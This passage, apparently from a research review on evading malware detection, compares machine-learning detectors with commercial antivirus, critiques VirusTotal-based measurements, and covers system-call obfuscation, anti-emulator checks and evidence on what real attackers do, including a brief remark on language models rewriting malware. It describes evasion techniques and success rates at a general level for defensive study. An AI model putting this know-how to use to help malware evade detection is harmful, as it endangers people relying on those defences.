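| C | 80.5% / 57.6% | 1.5% / 0.9% |
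| D | 91.9% / 95.2% | 6.2% / 6.6% |

The learned models kept detecting packed malware, but they also flagged a quarter to a third of packed benign files, much like the models in the packing studies. Product D could probably unpack the files before scanning them.

The comparison favoured the learned models in other ways. Even before packing, they flagged more benign files than any of the products did. The malware had also been in circulation for some time, so the products may have recognised many of the originals by exact signatures that any change to the file would break.

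Most importantly, the attacker made changes at random and learned nothing from the results. In another test, Fleshman and colleagues overwrote up to two kilobytes of each file with content from benign programs. This had almost no effect on the learned models, and the researchers concluded that adding benign bytes wasn't enough to evade them. GAMMA later evaded MalConv almost every time by adding far more benign content and using the model's feedback to choose it.

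The antivirus products clearly did better than the learned models in one test, in which Fleshman and colleagues hid a malicious routine inside benign programs by reusing instructions already there. The learned models' results hardly changed, whereas Product D flagged 33% of the altered programs, compared with 11% of the originals. A model trained specifically to recognise this kind of injection was right 97.6% of the time, so the other learned models had mainly lacked examples. A vendor may be able to write a signature for a new technique sooner than it can collect enough examples for training.

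### Commercial engines in 2026

*PhantomCall* tests four antivirus engines, installed in April 2026 with current signatures, on 5,029 files altered by PhantomCall and the same number altered by MalGuise. Three commercial engines missed 14% to 18% of the PhantomCall files and 15% to 16% of the MalGuise files. The fourth engine, which uses only signatures, missed 74% of the PhantomCall files and 75% of the MalGuise files.

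The paper's explanation is that the attacks leave a program's imported functions and text untouched, so the commercial engines can still use them, while the altered code breaks byte signatures. That is plausible, but the comparison gives no detection rates for the original files. Each engine missed similar shares of the two sets even though the attacks change files differently, which could mean that the engines had already missed many of the originals.

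The engines scanned the files without running them, so the test didn't cover behaviour monitoring, which might have caught more. On the other hand, the attacks had optimised the files against research models, and such attacks often don't work against commercial products. Košťál and Jureček describe an attack tool, AMG, that learned to evade EMBER 53.84% of the time. Its files evaded commercial engines on VirusTotal only 2.31% of the time on average, while files with random changes did so 11.65% of the time. AMG had evidently learned mostly weaknesses specific to EMBER.

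The paper on MalwareTotal, another tool in the same review, reports much higher evasion rates of 92.63% and 98.52% against two commercial products. GAMMA's rates against the same two were 17.33% and 14.93%. MalGuise's rates against five products, described earlier, ranged from 11% to 71%. These figures vary too much to support a general evasion rate for commercial software.

Attackers can buy an antivirus product and test their files on their own computers. They risk giving the vendor a copy of every attempt if they leave its cloud checks on, but without those checks the product may be weaker than the one their victims use.

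### What a scanning site measures

Many researchers use VirusTotal because installing dozens of antivirus products would take too much work. According to *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025), the site first looks up a file's hash among its stored results and forwards the file to the vendors only if it finds no match. A verdict may therefore be old, and a researcher who submits a new evasive file also sends it to the companies whose engines it evades.

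Meng and colleagues measured how changes to Android apps affect antivirus verdicts. They made about 179,000 altered versions of 23,184 apps and collected 971,000 reports over a month. The smallest change was to replace an app's digital signature, which anyone who modifies an app has to do before a phone will install it. The code stayed the same, but about a quarter of the malicious verdicts disappeared.

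An obfuscated app also has a new signature, so a researcher who compares it with the original may attribute the signature's effect to the obfuscation. The fair comparison is with an unobfuscated app that also has a new signature. The effect of changing the signature varied widely among engines. Averaged over three ways of removing or replacing it, one engine lost 79% of its malicious verdicts and another lost only 0.2%.

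Some of the malicious verdicts disappeared only temporarily. With a publicly available signing key, 25.4% were lost at first, but the loss fell to 12.8% when the site analysed the apps again. With a newly made key, it fell only from 24.2% to 23.3%. A study that used the publicly available key and scanned each app once could therefore report about twice as much evasion as one that scanned the apps again later.

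Meng and colleagues also emptied every method in an app's Java or Kotlin code, which contains the harmful part of most malware. The number of engines that flagged the malicious apps fell by 58% on average, so about two-fifths of the detections remained. Some engines were apparently relying on other files in the app. Rewriting only the code wouldn't affect those detections, but they are poor evidence that an engine has recognised harmful behaviour.

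The site's verdicts seldom reflected what an app does when it runs. The researchers built apps that contained no malware but downloaded it once started. Over seven days, only one engine flagged them. An antivirus product installed on a phone could still detect the malware when it was downloaded, so this result is better evidence about the site than about installed products.

Counting the engines that flag a file can mislead, because the same drop in detections matters more for some malware than for others. *AndroTruth* (2025), a collection of Android malware taken from expert reports, includes one family whose samples were each flagged by more than 42 engines and another with some samples that no engine flagged. Losing ten detections would matter little for the first family but could leave malware from a less recognised family undetected by any engine.

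### Does watching behaviour remove the problem?

Rewriting a function without changing what it does shouldn't affect a detector that works from behaviour, but malware can also change the record of its actions while doing the same harm. Banescu, Wüchner and colleagues (2015) tested this second kind of change in *FEEBO* on classifiers that use system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file.

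These classifiers break the record into n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive calls. Suppose a program opens a file, reads it, sends the contents and closes the connection. With $n = 3$, the record contains open–read–send and read–send–close. If the program also checks the system clock after reading and before sending, neither run remains. One inserted call can remove as many as $n-1$ runs, so longer runs are easier to disrupt.

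Banescu and colleagues ran 100 malicious programs with a tool that inserted extra calls and delayed others, while trying to keep the programs working. They tested 375 combinations of settings and trained the classifiers only on unaltered call records. Detection fell at an increasing rate as the records moved further from the originals, and inserting calls reduced it more than reordering them. As expected, detection fell more for classifiers that used longer runs of calls.

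Banescu and colleagues tested only one kind of behavioural classifier, used 100 benign programs for comparison, and didn't retrain the classifiers on altered records. A detector that looked for a harmful result, such as hundreds of encrypted documents, could ignore the extra system calls. The team also wrote that real malware still rarely disguised its system calls, so in 2015 the findings were mostly a warning about what attackers might do.

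Malware can instead avoid doing anything harmful while under observation. In *Assessing the Capability of Android Dynamic Analysis Tools*, Suo, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested six analysis tools on 1,615 apps, 758 of them malicious. Many Android apps check for an emulator, a debugger or signs of tampering, and may shut down or disable features if they detect any of these. Legitimate developers use such checks to protect their software.

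The researchers set up an emulator to trigger as many of these checks as possible, sent each app 50,000 random inputs and measured how much of its code ran. A tool that got around the checks should have made more code run than in the unmodified app. All six tools instead reduced the amount, though the best did so only slightly. Apps didn't need many checks to resist the tools, since the largest drop was between apps with no checks and apps with one to five.

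Part of the reduction may come from broken apps rather than resistance, because the tools insert their own code into an app and can break it. Suo and colleagues counted an app that no longer ran as having run none of its code. They also measured how much code ran, not whether a detector would catch the malware, and a detector may need only a small amount of code to run to identify it.

Monitoring on the user's device avoids some of these difficulties. Malware that waits until it reaches a real victim must eventually act there, where the product can observe it. But the program is already running by then, so the product may stop it only after it has stolen or damaged something.

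### What attackers do in practice

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for real attacks that used the methods researchers study. They found none in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures and misuse. They also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022, the company's detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages.

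Most of these phishing pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a smaller group that the researchers examined closely, the attackers seemed to have used tricks known for decades. The researchers had to infer this from the pages, and *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) notes that only the attackers could confirm it.

The sample of 9,000 also leaves out any page that fooled the detector completely, because that page would have received a confident "benign" verdict. Incident databases similarly miss attacks that nobody noticed or worked out. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove that real attackers don't use gradients. Reports of real attacks also need checking. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) notes that academics carried out some supposedly real-world attacks without malicious intent.

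Attackers have good reason to use simple methods. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that researchers should measure an attack by all the resources it requires, including human effort, because a real attacker will choose the working method that requires the fewest. In a 2021 contest to evade an unfamiliar phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their own expertise. A layered system makes attacks even harder. In Facebook's spam detection, early layers block large-scale attacks, including those that depend on many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning models.

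This evidence concerns phishing and spam. For malware files, the best evidence of what attackers do is their heavy use of packing, described earlier, which takes little effort and requires no knowledge of the classifier. Gradient-based attacks can still be the easier option when a vendor publishes part of its system, as Nasr and colleagues argue was true of the email service.

Language models could also change how much work it takes to evade detection. A malware author with the source code could have a model rewrite it, which might alter far more of the finished file than substituting a few instructions. The new file would no longer match the old file's hash and might avoid many byte signatures, but antivirus software could still monitor its behaviour. The author would also have to test each version, because a model can introduce errors. Apruzzese and colleagues gathered their phishing data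 in 2022, so the data can't show how often attackers now use language models this way, or how well the method works.
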